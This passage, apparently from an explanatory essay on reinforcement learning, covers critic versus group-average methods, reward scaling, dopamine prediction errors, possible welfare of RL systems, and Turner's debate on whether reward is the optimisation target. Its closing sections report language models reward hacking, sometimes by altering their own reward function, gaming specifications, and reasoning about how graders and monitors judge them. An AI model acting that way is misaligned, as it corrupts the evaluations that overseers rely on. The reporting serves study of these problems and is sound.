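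In an experiment that trained on data from slightly outdated policies, VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps and ordinary GRPO after about 160. Both lacked SAO's rule of ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. Adding this rule made GRPO stable, so some of the problems that researchers blame on critics, or on their absence, may come from stale data.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for other causes. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve at least some of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% reward. Two common choices made training worse:

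- **Unlimited forecasts:** Rewards were 0 or 1, but the critic could predict values outside that range, and did. Limiting its output to the range stabilised training.
- **Normalised advantages:** Dividing advantages by their standard deviation keeps updates large even when the policy is nearly perfect, so what remains is mostly amplified noise. Subtracting the average can also reverse a sign. Advantages of 0.1 and 0.5 become −0.2 and 0.2, so training discourages an action that did better than expected.

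They also found a case where a good fit was misleading. When the critic trained on bootstrapped targets, it soon explained almost all of their variation, because the targets contained its own forecasts and so were easy to match. Yet the policy's training remained unstable. Training the critic on the final reward instead made the fit look worse but improved the policy.

In a comparison with Dr. GRPO, the resulting method, BPCO, used one answer per prompt while Dr. GRPO used 16, with the same total number of answers for each. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 40,000 problems and with one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about equally well with the other. Qi and colleagues note that this comparison doesn't count the critic's extra computation and memory.

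Other results make the case for critics less clear. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics can distinguish between answers but fail to track changes in value within one answer. Such a critic can still serve as a baseline, but it loses its main advantage over a group average, which is assigning credit to individual steps. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on one answer per prompt without a critic, using the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. Training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,450 on a 30-billion-parameter one. They found that this baseline worked only when combined with their other changes, which may help explain why simpler averages did poorly against SAO.

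### When a critic is worth its cost

Most of these papers compare complete training recipes at one batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and varies the number of attempts per update. It reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

They judged a gradient estimate by how closely it points in the direction of the true policy gradient, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a batch of B attempts, the expected match is approximately

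c/√(1 + ν/B)

Here c measures how well the average estimate matches the true direction, and ν (nu) measures the noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but can't raise the match above c. A critic usually lowers the noise, but its errors can lower c.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 10 attempts per batch, the match is 0.24 for PPO and 0.10 for GRPO. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two methods have the same match at 1,500 attempts per batch.

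The experiments followed this pattern. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO (without division by the standard deviation) stayed ahead of PPO on two simulated control tasks. At the start of a long episode, "heavy" PPO relied almost entirely on the critic's forecasts, while "light" PPO gave the actual return about half the weight.

| Task | Actions per episode | Against heavy bootstrapping | Against light bootstrapping |
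|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,096 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tied at 65,536 | PPO still ahead |

Longer episodes spread a single reward over more actions, which adds noise. When episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, ν for GRPO rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. Removing bootstrapping from PPO, so that the critic served only as a baseline, changed scores by at most 0.004 from the light version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the critic's benefit in these tasks therefore came from serving as a baseline.

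The language-model results were similar. With a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each batch had 4 or 16 attempts. GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, in which a four-billion-parameter model issued commands to a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. At a batch size of 2,048, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

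These results fit the successes of VAPO and SAO, which used batches of 512 and 128. They also fit *Li²SAO* (2026), which reproduced SAO without its pretrained critic, which isn't publicly available. GRPO did better on reasoning problems with a single answer, and the critic on tasks with many steps. Training with the critic started slowly because the critic was still poor, so *Li²SAO* starts with group averages and switches to the critic later.

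Wei and colleagues also estimated how much computing each method used. On the command-line tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 took 91 GPU-hours to match GRPO with a batch of 512, which took 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing. A critic is therefore most useful when attempts are scarce and require a lot of computing, while group averages require less computing when a system can run large batches.

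The comparison has limits. The critics used information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers or the tests used for grading, which may not be available for every task. The language models were small, and each command-line result comes from a single training run.

### Do value-based methods scale?

PPO and GRPO need fresh data because the policy gradient is an average over what the current policy does. Q-learning can reuse old data, which is useful for robots and other systems where collecting experience is slow. But deep Q-learning has a reputation for behaving unpredictably as training scales up, partly because TD learning can be unstable.

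Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, challenged that reputation. They studied three value-based algorithms, mostly on simulated robots, and measured how much data each needed to reach a given score. The main setting was σ, the number of training updates per new data point. The data requirement followed

data needed ≈ minimum + (β/σ)ᵅ

where the minimum, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Suppose the minimum is 100,000 steps of experience, and the second term is 400,000/√σ. The table shows the trade-off.

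| Updates per data point | Data needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 16 | 200,000 | 3,200,000 |

More updates reduce the amount of data needed but require more computing, and no amount of computing can reduce the data needed below the minimum. Rybkin and colleagues used smaller runs to predict how much data and computing larger runs would need, and how best to divide a budget between the two. The predictions depended on using smaller batches and lower learning rates as σ rose. Otherwise, the predictor overfitted to old data, so its TD error was low in training but not on the states that the new policy visited.

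They kept the network size fixed. In their later work on compute-optimal scaling, Fu and colleagues also varied network size and found that larger networks and more updates per data point both reduced the data needed. For each target amount of data, one combination of the two required the least computing. Increasing only one of them required substantially more data to reach the same performance.

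These studies didn't compare value-based methods with policy gradients, so predictable scaling doesn't show that value-based methods need less computing. The formulas also have no term for task length, although longer tasks give errors more steps to build up when each target depends on the next forecast. Wei and colleagues found that longer episodes favoured the critic, but they trained their critics on full returns, so we can't tell from their result whether Q-learning, which uses one-step targets, would have the same advantage.

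## Is a large loss a punishment?

A value predictor's loss measures how far its forecasts are from the rewards, so a high loss doesn't necessarily mean that the system has done badly or that the update that follows is a punishment. That misreading is natural because training always works to reduce the loss.

### Four cases of reward and forecast

Suppose an action ends the episode, so the target for its forecast is the reward. The outcome can be good or bad, and the forecast may or may not have been accurate. The table uses a step size of 0.5.

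| Outcome | Forecast | Reward | TD error | Loss | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and expected | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Good and unexpected | 0 | 4 | +4 | 16 | 2 |
| Bad and expected | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Bad and unexpected | 4 | 0 | −4 | 16 | 2 |

The loss is high in the two unexpected cases, whereas a punishment would be high in the two bad cases and low in the two good ones. The worst outcome, a reward of −5, has no loss because the system predicted it. The loss is 16 both when the system gets a reward of 4 that it didn't expect, as on its first visit to Go in the earlier three-episode example, and when it expects a reward of 4 and gets nothing.

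The loss is the square of the TD error, so it is positive whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted. The sign of the TD error determines the direction of the update. After the unexpected reward of 4, the forecast rises and the system becomes more likely to choose the action again, whereas a punishment would make it less likely to.

The third row also shows how a system avoids bad outcomes. The forecast of −5 is correct, so training doesn't change it, and a system that chooses greedily won't take the action when a better one is available. It avoids the action because the forecast is low, not because the loss is high. The system also never receives the loss as a reward, although this doesn't settle what a trained system ends up aiming at.

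### Four meanings of punishment

Part of the confusion comes from the word "punishment", which can refer to at least four different quantities in reinforcement learning:

- A negative reward is a number below zero from the environment. It lowers the return.
- A negative TD error means that the outcome fell short of the forecast. It lowers the forecast.
- A negative advantage means that the action is worth less than the policy's average in that state. A policy-gradient method makes such an action less likely.
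- A high loss means that the forecast was far from its target, in either direction. With squared error, it leads to a large correction.

Each of these except the first can occur while the reward is positive. The table gives an example of each for a system that chooses by coin toss. The first row adds a state in which one action gives −5 and the other −9, so the average is −7.

| Event | Reward | TD error | Advantage | Loss |
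|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action that gives −5, forecast at −5 | −5 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Left, forecast at 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Go, forecast at 5 | 4 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Go, forecast at 0 | 4 | +4 | +2 | 16 |

In the first row, a policy-gradient method with an accurate baseline would make the action more likely despite its negative reward, because the alternative is worse. In the second row, the same method would make Left less likely despite its positive reward, because Right is worth 1.8. In the third row, the forecast for Go falls even though Go is the best action at M.

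The TD errors in the table come from a predictor of action values, but an actor-critic method often predicts state values instead and uses the TD error to estimate the advantage. If that critic correctly predicts a value of 1.4 for S, going Left gives a TD error of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, the same as the advantage. A negative TD error then makes the action less likely, which is close to the everyday meaning of punishment. A large loss is the least like a punishment, because the loss alone doesn't indicate whether the action will become more or less attractive.

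### Where zero lies on the reward scale

Even a negative reward isn't always bad in an absolute sense, because the people who set the task partly choose where zero lies. Suppose they add the same constant c to every reward in a task that never ends. Every return then gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

*Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) derives this result for the optimal action values. With γ = 0.9 and c = −5, every value falls by 50. If the best action was worth 36 and the next best 10, they are now worth −14 and −40. Both values are negative, but the best action still leads by 26, so the system makes the same choice.

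The TD errors don't change either, provided the forecasts shift along with the true values. The reward is 5 lower and the discounted next forecast is 45 lower, so the target and the current forecast are both 50 lower. Two systems can therefore have identical losses and behaviour even if one receives only positive rewards and the other only negative ones.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best choices unchanged too, even in tasks that end. But it scales the errors, so the size of a loss means little unless you know the scale of the rewards.

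Adding a constant c to every reward can change the best choice when episodes differ in length. In the small task, choosing Left adds c to the return once, giving 1 + c. Choosing Right and then Go adds it twice, the second time discounted, giving 3.6 + 1.9c.

| Constant added to each reward | Left | Right, then Go | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.6 | Right |
| −2 | −1 | −0.2 | Right |
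| −5 | −4 | −5.9 | Left |

The choice switches when c falls below about −2.9, because the penalty for an extra step then outweighs the reward for Go. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes how, in general, subtracting a large enough constant makes it best to end the episode as quickly as possible, and adding a large enough one makes it best to prolong it.

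They also give a correction, which treats the end of an episode as a state that repeats forever with a reward of 0 and shifts those rewards too. This gives the end a value of c/(1 − γ), which is −50 when c is −5. Left is then worth 1 − 5 + 0.9 × (−50) = −49, and Right followed by Go is worth −46.4. Right leads by 2.6, as in the original task.

De Asis and colleagues wanted to shift rewards because it can speed up learning. If a continuing task has an average reward of 5 and γ is 0.99, the values share an offset of about 500. A predictor that starts at 0 has to learn that offset as well as the differences between states. Subtracting the average reward leaves it with much less to learn. De Asis and colleagues found that, with their correction, this could also reduce the experience needed in tasks that end.

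### Words from animal learning

The terms "reward" and "punishment" came to computer science from experiments on animals. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces them to Edward Thorndike, who watched cats learn by trial and error to solve puzzles. According to his law of effect, pleasant outcomes make an action more likely and unpleasant outcomes make it less likely. Ivan Pavlov studied prediction instead. His animals learned to respond to a neutral signal that regularly came before food.

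Psychologists later gave "reinforcement" and "punishment" narrower meanings that don't match the sign of a reward. "Negative reinforcement" strengthens an action because it removes something unpleasant, as when a drug relieves withdrawal symptoms. "Positive punishment" weakens an action because it causes something unpleasant. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, points out that a negative reward in a computer program can contribute to either. For example, a robot that receives −1 at every step until it reaches a door may learn both to go to the door and to avoid detours.

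The idea that learning depends on prediction errors came later. Leon Kamin trained rats until one signal fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second signal together with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second signal, an effect called blocking. If learning depended only on how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome was, or on how close in time it was to the signal, the rats should have learned about the second signal too.

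The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 explains blocking by making learning proportional to the difference between the outcome and the combined prediction of all the signals present. Suppose a light already predicts food worth 4, and a sound's prediction starts at 0. When both come before the same food, their combined prediction is 4 and the error is 0, so the sound's prediction stays at 0. This is the good and expected case from the first table. The food is still worth 4, but it no longer changes the predictions.

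The Rescorla-Wagner model does not represent time within a trial. TD learning extends it by comparing predictions from one moment to the next, so a signal can acquire value before the food arrives. In both models, a signed prediction error drives learning, although researchers kept calling the outcomes rewards and punishments.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The same calculation appeared in brain research in the 1990s. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the TD error with the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger long linked to reward. The recordings came from monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice after a small light came on.

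Early in training, most of these neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the light came on but the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, their firing dropped well below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have arrived.

The TD error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 4, there is no discounting, and the light comes on at an unpredictable time, so the forecast before the light is about 0.

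| Event after training | Calculation | TD error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 4 − 0 | +4 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 4 + 0 − 4 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice doesn't arrive | 0 + 0 − 4 | −4 | Dip |

The dip occurs when expected juice doesn't arrive, even if nothing painful happens. The neurons don't track the squared loss, which would be 16 for both the light and the missing juice. Schultz and colleagues reported that 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons responded to rewarding events in this way. Unpleasant events, such as a puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth, didn't produce the same bursts.

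The parallel is strong evidence that brains calculate something like a TD error, but it doesn't prove that dopamine causes learning. Later experiments tested this by controlling dopamine neurons with light. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, stimulating the neurons at the time of an expected reward made rats learn about a signal when blocking would otherwise have prevented that learning. Inhibiting the neurons had effects like those of a negative prediction error.

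### The dispute over dopamine

Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine signals a TD error or something that only resembles one. Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to either substantially improve the TD account or abandon it. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain respond differently, and the responses of many don't resemble a TD error at all. In some experiments, dopamine release rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which a small change to the model can explain. Dopamine's role in learning associations that involve no reward is harder to explain, because the basic theory includes only errors in predicted reward.

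In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenge the theory's account of how quickly animals learn. They trained thirsty mice to associate a short tone with sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and another about 600.

| Average number of trials before | 60-second wait | 600-second wait |
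|---|---|---|
| Dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Mice that waited ten times as long between trials needed about a tenth as many trials, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. A separate group also waited about 60 seconds between trials but had only six trials a day, the same number as the 600-second group. These mice learned about as slowly per trial as the first group, which counts against thirst or overnight rest as the explanation. The pattern also held when the researchers paired a signal with electric shocks. Mice that waited three times as long between shocks learned in a third as many trials.

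Standard TD learning doesn't require the step size to grow in proportion to the time between rewards, because the step size is a free setting. Burke and colleagues prefer a model called ANCCR, in which the animal looks back after a reward and learns whether a signal came before it more often than expected by chance. The animal then converts what it learned into a prediction.

Burke and colleagues also tested when the dip appears. In the basic TD account, once the tone has a positive value, a missing reward should produce a negative error. In mice rewarded on half the trials, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip appeared only after about 107. This result comes from six mice, and they accept that a modified TD model, in which animals learn the association before the timing of the reward, might explain it.

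Other evidence favours the TD account. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between the usual trials. Licking and the dopamine response to the original signal both declined when the extra rewards were unsignalled, but neither changed when a different signal came before them. They argue that this conflicts with the new causal-learning account. A TD model can produce the result because unsignalled rewards raise the forecast during the wait between trials, so the original signal causes a smaller rise. If a second signal predicts the extra rewards, the forecast during the wait need not rise as much. Burrell, Murthy and colleagues (2025), from the same group, make the case for TD learning in the title of a conference abstract, *Temporal difference learning models explain behavior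 and dopamine during contingency degradation*.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a reply from supporters of ANCCR, calls this interpretation "premature". If mice treat the two signals as similar, the signalled extra rewards still support the general belief that a signal comes before a reward, and this could protect the original association. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how mice generalise between signals, which the comparison wasn't designed to measure.

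Two other recent papers keep the idea of a prediction error but change its role. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* found that dopamine in one region, the dorsolateral striatum, matched an error in a prediction based only on the visible stimulus, whereas the full TD error would use everything the animal knows. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that bursts of dopamine directly prompt an animal's response as well as changing what it predicts.

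Evidence from healthy people has been scarce because researchers couldn't measure fast dopamine signals in them. Sands, Batten and colleagues measured these signals inside the nose in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning* (preprint, October 2026). With both drinks and money as rewards, the dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it. When the researchers changed the size or timing of the money without warning, the pattern adjusted quickly. This matches a TD error, but it may not settle the dispute with ANCCR, which also predicts a dopamine response to cues that precede rewards.

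### Could these signals matter for welfare?

Some writers ask whether reinforcement learning could be good or bad for the system itself, because of its similarity to animal brains. Tomasik argues that it could, to a very small degree, because sentience comes in degrees and artificial reinforcement learning is a simple version of a process important to animal welfare. He concludes that even simple programs deserve a little moral consideration. He adds that people who think consciousness is all-or-nothing should still give some probability to a system being conscious.

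His estimates are modest, and he calls them guesses. He suggests a fruit fly might matter thousands of times more than a program from 2014 for each learning update. But computers update so quickly that the programs on a graduate student's laptop might together matter about as much as one insect.

Many people would reject the argument at its first or second step. On one theory of consciousness, experience depends on the electrochemistry of living brains, so a program could copy the TD error exactly and feel nothing. Tomasik finds this view implausible because it doesn't explain why that chemistry should matter. A critic could also accept that sentience comes in degrees and still deny that a table of four numbers is sentient at all.

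Even if one accepts the argument, the loss need not measure suffering. Tomasik separates liking an outcome from learning from it, and suggests that pleasure comes from the reward while the TD error updates behaviour. A trained animal's dopamine rises at the signal for food, but most of the enjoyment comes from the food itself. But Tomasik also cites Winsby (2013), who observed that training a neural network through negative experiences might count as inflicting pain.

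Tomasik also uses the shift in the reward scale to argue that a minus sign alone can't distinguish pain from pleasure. His example is a program that balances a pole and receives 0 until the pole falls, then −1. If the program runs for a fixed number of steps, adding a large constant to every reward makes them all positive without changing the program's behaviour. He finds it absurd that this could turn suffering into happiness. He acknowledges that the point also weakens his own advice that programmers should use rewards instead of punishments. In a task of fixed length, they could follow that advice by adding a constant, and the system would behave exactly as before.

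He considers several other places to put the boundary:

- An experience might be bad if the system would prefer to have no experience at all. A system that can end its own run may do so early when its rewards are negative, as the small task showed with c = −5. But Tomasik notes that people would still distinguish pain from pleasure if they knew exactly when they would die. He also notes that the choice depends on the value assigned to the end. In the small task, changing that value from 0 to −50 made the longer route best again.
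- An experience might be bad if the system tries to avoid it, and good if it seeks it. Yet the pole-balancing program could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one, and its behaviour is the same either way.
- The difference might lie in how the system processes the signal. Some researchers have proposed that brains use dopamine for better-than-expected outcomes and serotonin, another chemical messenger, for worse ones. A standard TD program uses one number for both.
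- Pain might feel different because of everything else that happens in the brain at the same time. A small program has little else going on.

Tomasik doesn't confidently choose between them, and he recommends caution about running very large numbers of such programs, perhaps even those with only positive rewards.

In an endless task, or one of fixed length, a system with positive rewards behaves the same as a copy whose rewards are all lowered by the same amount until they are negative. Anyone who judges welfare only by behaviour must therefore give the same verdict on both. Someone who thinks internal processes matter can still distinguish the two, but needs a reason why the difference in the numbers affects experience. The equations of reinforcement learning don't show whether either system has any experience.

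The loss could measure distress only if surprise itself were unpleasant, even when the reward was higher than predicted. An unexpected reward of 4 would then be as distressing as expecting 4 and getting 0, and a fully expected reward of −5 wouldn't be distressing at all.

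## Does the trained system aim at low error or at reward?

Training reduces the predictor's error, but the standard update gives the system no incentive to look for situations it can predict easily. Whether a system trained with rewards will pursue reward depends on what it has learned, and researchers have only recently begun to test this.

### Why the system doesn't seek predictable situations

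In the earlier choice between a gamble worth 3 on average and a sure payment of 2, a fully trained greedy system gambles every time, even though its squared prediction error still averages 21 on the gamble and would be zero on the sure payment. A system that sought predictable situations would switch to the sure payment and earn 1 point less reward per episode on average.

Let p be the probability that the system gambles, f its forecast for the gamble and g its forecast for the sure payment. The average loss is

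p × [(f − 3)² + 21] + (1 − p) × (g − 2)²

This loss would fall if the forecasts moved closer to 3 and 2, or if the system gambled less often. The TD update makes only the first change, because it takes the recorded action as given and adjusts the forecast for it. Once the forecasts are right, the loss is 21p. Lowering p would reduce it further, but no update calculates how the loss changes with p. The system picks the action with the higher forecast, 3 over 2, so p is 1.

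In longer tasks, the policy determines how often each state appears in the data, and the TD update doesn't account for that effect too. The residual-gradient method doesn't either, because it adjusts the forecast for the next state but not the choice of which state to visit. In some actor-critic systems, the actor and critic share layers, so training the critic can also change the actor's choices. But the critic's gradient contains no information about which actions lead to predictable states, so it doesn't systematically shift the actor towards those actions.

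Bad luck can produce behaviour that looks like a preference for predictability. Suppose the forecasts start at their correct values, 3 for the gamble and 2 for the sure payment, and the step size is 0.5. The first gamble has a 70% chance of paying nothing. If that happens, its forecast falls to 1.5, and a greedy system takes the sure payment from then on. If the gamble pays 10 instead, the error is larger (7 rather than 3), but the forecast rises to 6.5 and the system gambles again. So the system abandons the gamble because the forecast is low, not because the error was large. Smaller steps and occasional random actions make this mistake less likely.

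### The dark-room objection

Some theories of the brain claim that actions reduce prediction error. In active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, an animal's brain constantly predicts its sensory input. The animal can reduce any error by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true. If it is colder than its brain predicts, for example, it can move into the sun.

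Critics object that an animal trying to minimise prediction error should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room is hard to predict. Defenders reply that some predictions are built in and hard to unlearn. If an animal expects to be fed and warm, its prediction error will grow as it gets hungrier in the dark room, so it will leave. In versions of the theory that also give value to information, the animal has a second reason to explore.

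The small task shows how the reply works. A system that always goes Left soon predicts its reward of 1 perfectly, and if it acted only to reduce error, it would have no reason to try anything else. But if it has a fixed expectation of receiving 4 in every episode, Left leaves an error of 3 and Right followed by Go leaves none, so the system goes Right.

The reply works because the fixed expectation acts as a reward. A value predictor has no fixed expectation, so if it forecasts 4 and the system receives 1, training lowers the forecast.

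### Designs that could favour predictability

Programmers could create the incentive deliberately by subtracting the squared error from the reward. The gamble would then be worth 3 − 21 = −18 on average, and the system would learn to take the sure payment. (Some exploration methods do the opposite and add prediction error to the reward, so the system seeks surprises.) The incentive could also appear if the environment were a differentiable simulator and the loss gradient passed through it to the actions.

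Selection among whole training runs can also favour predictability, though less obviously. Suppose one run produces a system that takes the sure payment and another produces a system that gambles. An engineer who keeps the run with the lower loss keeps the first system, which earns less reward. The engineer's choice favours predictability even though no update within either run did. If engineers repeatedly varied the settings of the lowest-loss run and selected again, they could end up with settings that reliably lead to predictable situations.

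*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes learning on two levels, in which a slow outer loss trains and constrains a faster inner one. Its examples of outer losses are real outcomes such as death and bankruptcy, which can correct an inner loss that has gone wrong. Engineers should choose between training runs by return rather than prediction error because, of the two, only the return can provide that correction.

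### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over completing its task if it could have only one.

His example is a robot whose trainers press a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press changes the robot's parameters so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. While it works, the robot processes information about trash and bins, so training strengthens the computations that do this. The robot may later learn what the button does. But it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened that motive, and knowing about the button gives it no reason to press it.

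Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce systems that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot receives a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for spreading genes but didn't produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes.

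Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that these theorems require the system to try every action, including those that would destroy it or change what it wants, and that a capable system in the real world wouldn't explore this way. A robot that wants clean rooms would also have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it could replace that goal with a desire to press buttons.

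Turner left open the possibility that reward could become a goal. He expected capable systems to care about it weakly, and said he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. In September 2023 he added a note that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods don't learn to predict how the environment will respond to actions.

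Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates the argument in terms of selection. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the network doesn't receive the reward as an input. The network acts, an outside program scores the episodes, and the parameters change before the next episodes. Ringer therefore suggests that training is closer to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, and he rejects the comparison with a dog that learns to sit for biscuits.

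He applies this to CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained system still ran to the right. The reward had selected for both moving towards the coin and moving right, because the two always coincided in the training levels.

Ringer doesn't conclude that such systems are safe. People may reward an answer without noticing that it's misleading, which makes similar answers more likely even if the model doesn't aim at reward. Training could also produce a model with an internal goal closely tied to its score, and deceiving people could then serve that goal.

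### Does the argument cover value-based systems?

Training fits a Q-learning system's predictions of return only to what the system has experienced. Those predictions determine which action it chooses, so the system isn't a clear counterexample, even though it explicitly chooses the action with the highest predicted return.

If someone swaps the rewards for Go and Stop after training in the small task has ended, the system still predicts a reward of 4 for Go, so it keeps choosing Go and receives 0. It acts on its predictions of the old reward and can't adapt unless training resumes.

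Now suppose training continues and S gains a third action, Press, which gives a reward of 100 and does nothing else. The estimate for Press starts at 0, so a greedy system doesn't choose it. If the system tries Press once by chance, a step size of 0.5 raises the estimate to 50, and the system presses from then on. So with enough exploration, Q-learning does produce a system that prefers reward to its intended task. Turner accepts that early exploration could have this effect, and advises keeping the button away from the system until it can predict what pressing it would do.

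The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Turner's post that a policy of choosing whatever seems likely to earn reward will tend to outperform a policy of completing the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select reward-seeking policies once systems understand the world well enough. Turner replied that gradient descent searches for high-reward policies in basic policy gradient methods, but not in a deep Q-network. He is right, since a deep Q-network's gradient reduces prediction error, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because greedy choice still favours actions that have earned more reward.

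The disagreement depends largely on how often something other than completing the task earns the highest reward during training. If completing the task always earns the highest reward, training favours neither the goal of completing the task nor the goal of getting reward. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that a system trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like, which would give reward-seeking a small but steady advantage. Steven Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that a system "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. If a system first learns the goal of completing its tasks, it may avoid the exploration that would change that goal.

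### Systems that do optimise reward

Some systems use a reward function whenever they act. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. An online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gives this as an example of optimising reward, along with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that evaluated moves by combining a learned value estimate with the results of simulated games. Turner agrees that a system optimises reward if it mainly searches for actions that score well on an explicit reward function. He does not count AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, whose search evaluates positions with a learned network.

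Another answer in the same discussion argues that even a model-free method can produce a system that optimises reward. Its example has two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs to choose the rewarded lever. If someone swaps the rewards after training stops, the network keeps choosing the same lever.

A recurrent network, which has a memory, behaves differently if the levers swapped from time to time during training and its inputs include its past rewards. After a later swap, it might choose the wrong lever about five times and then switch to the right one, although its parameters no longer change. REINFORCE has trained a network that itself learns from rewards. So a trained system may plan ahead whether or not its training method does. Evolution doesn't plan, as the answer notes, but it produced people who plan how to win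 at Go.

This example weakens Ringer's argument as it applies to systems that can observe their rewards. But it doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Collecting payments is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between reward and something else.

Researchers also seek high reward when they choose between algorithms. They keep those whose trained systems achieve the highest return, so reward influences which methods stay in use even if no trained system aims at it.

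### Reward hacking

Language models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returns the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some readers took it as proof that Turner was wrong.

Turner replied in a later post that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. He argues that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which his original post wasn't about. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on increasingly serious forms of cheating. The model altered its own reward function in far less than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

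He withdrew one of his original arguments. He had assumed that a system learns about reward too late in training for it to become a main goal, but a language model has already learned about reward from its pretraining text, so further training could reinforce reasoning about it from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. A system would contradict this prediction only if it chose reward over its task in more than 70% of clear choices across varied settings, without having been told or shown how to do so, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

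Critics answer that one would expect a model that optimises reward to cheat on tests. The same cheating could also come from a learned habit, or from a model that pursues a high score for some other purpose. When a model writes about getting a higher reward, the phrase may only refer to doing well.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds designed to reveal unsafe behaviour. Even without training on these tasks, leading models gamed the specification, achieving high visible rewards but doing poorly on hidden safety goals. Reinforcement learning didn't correct the problem. The results don't show whether the models wanted the reward.

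### Models that reason about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked at what models write while they reason. It examined part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how its work might be graded or monitored. This happened in tests of alignment and capability, and in games.

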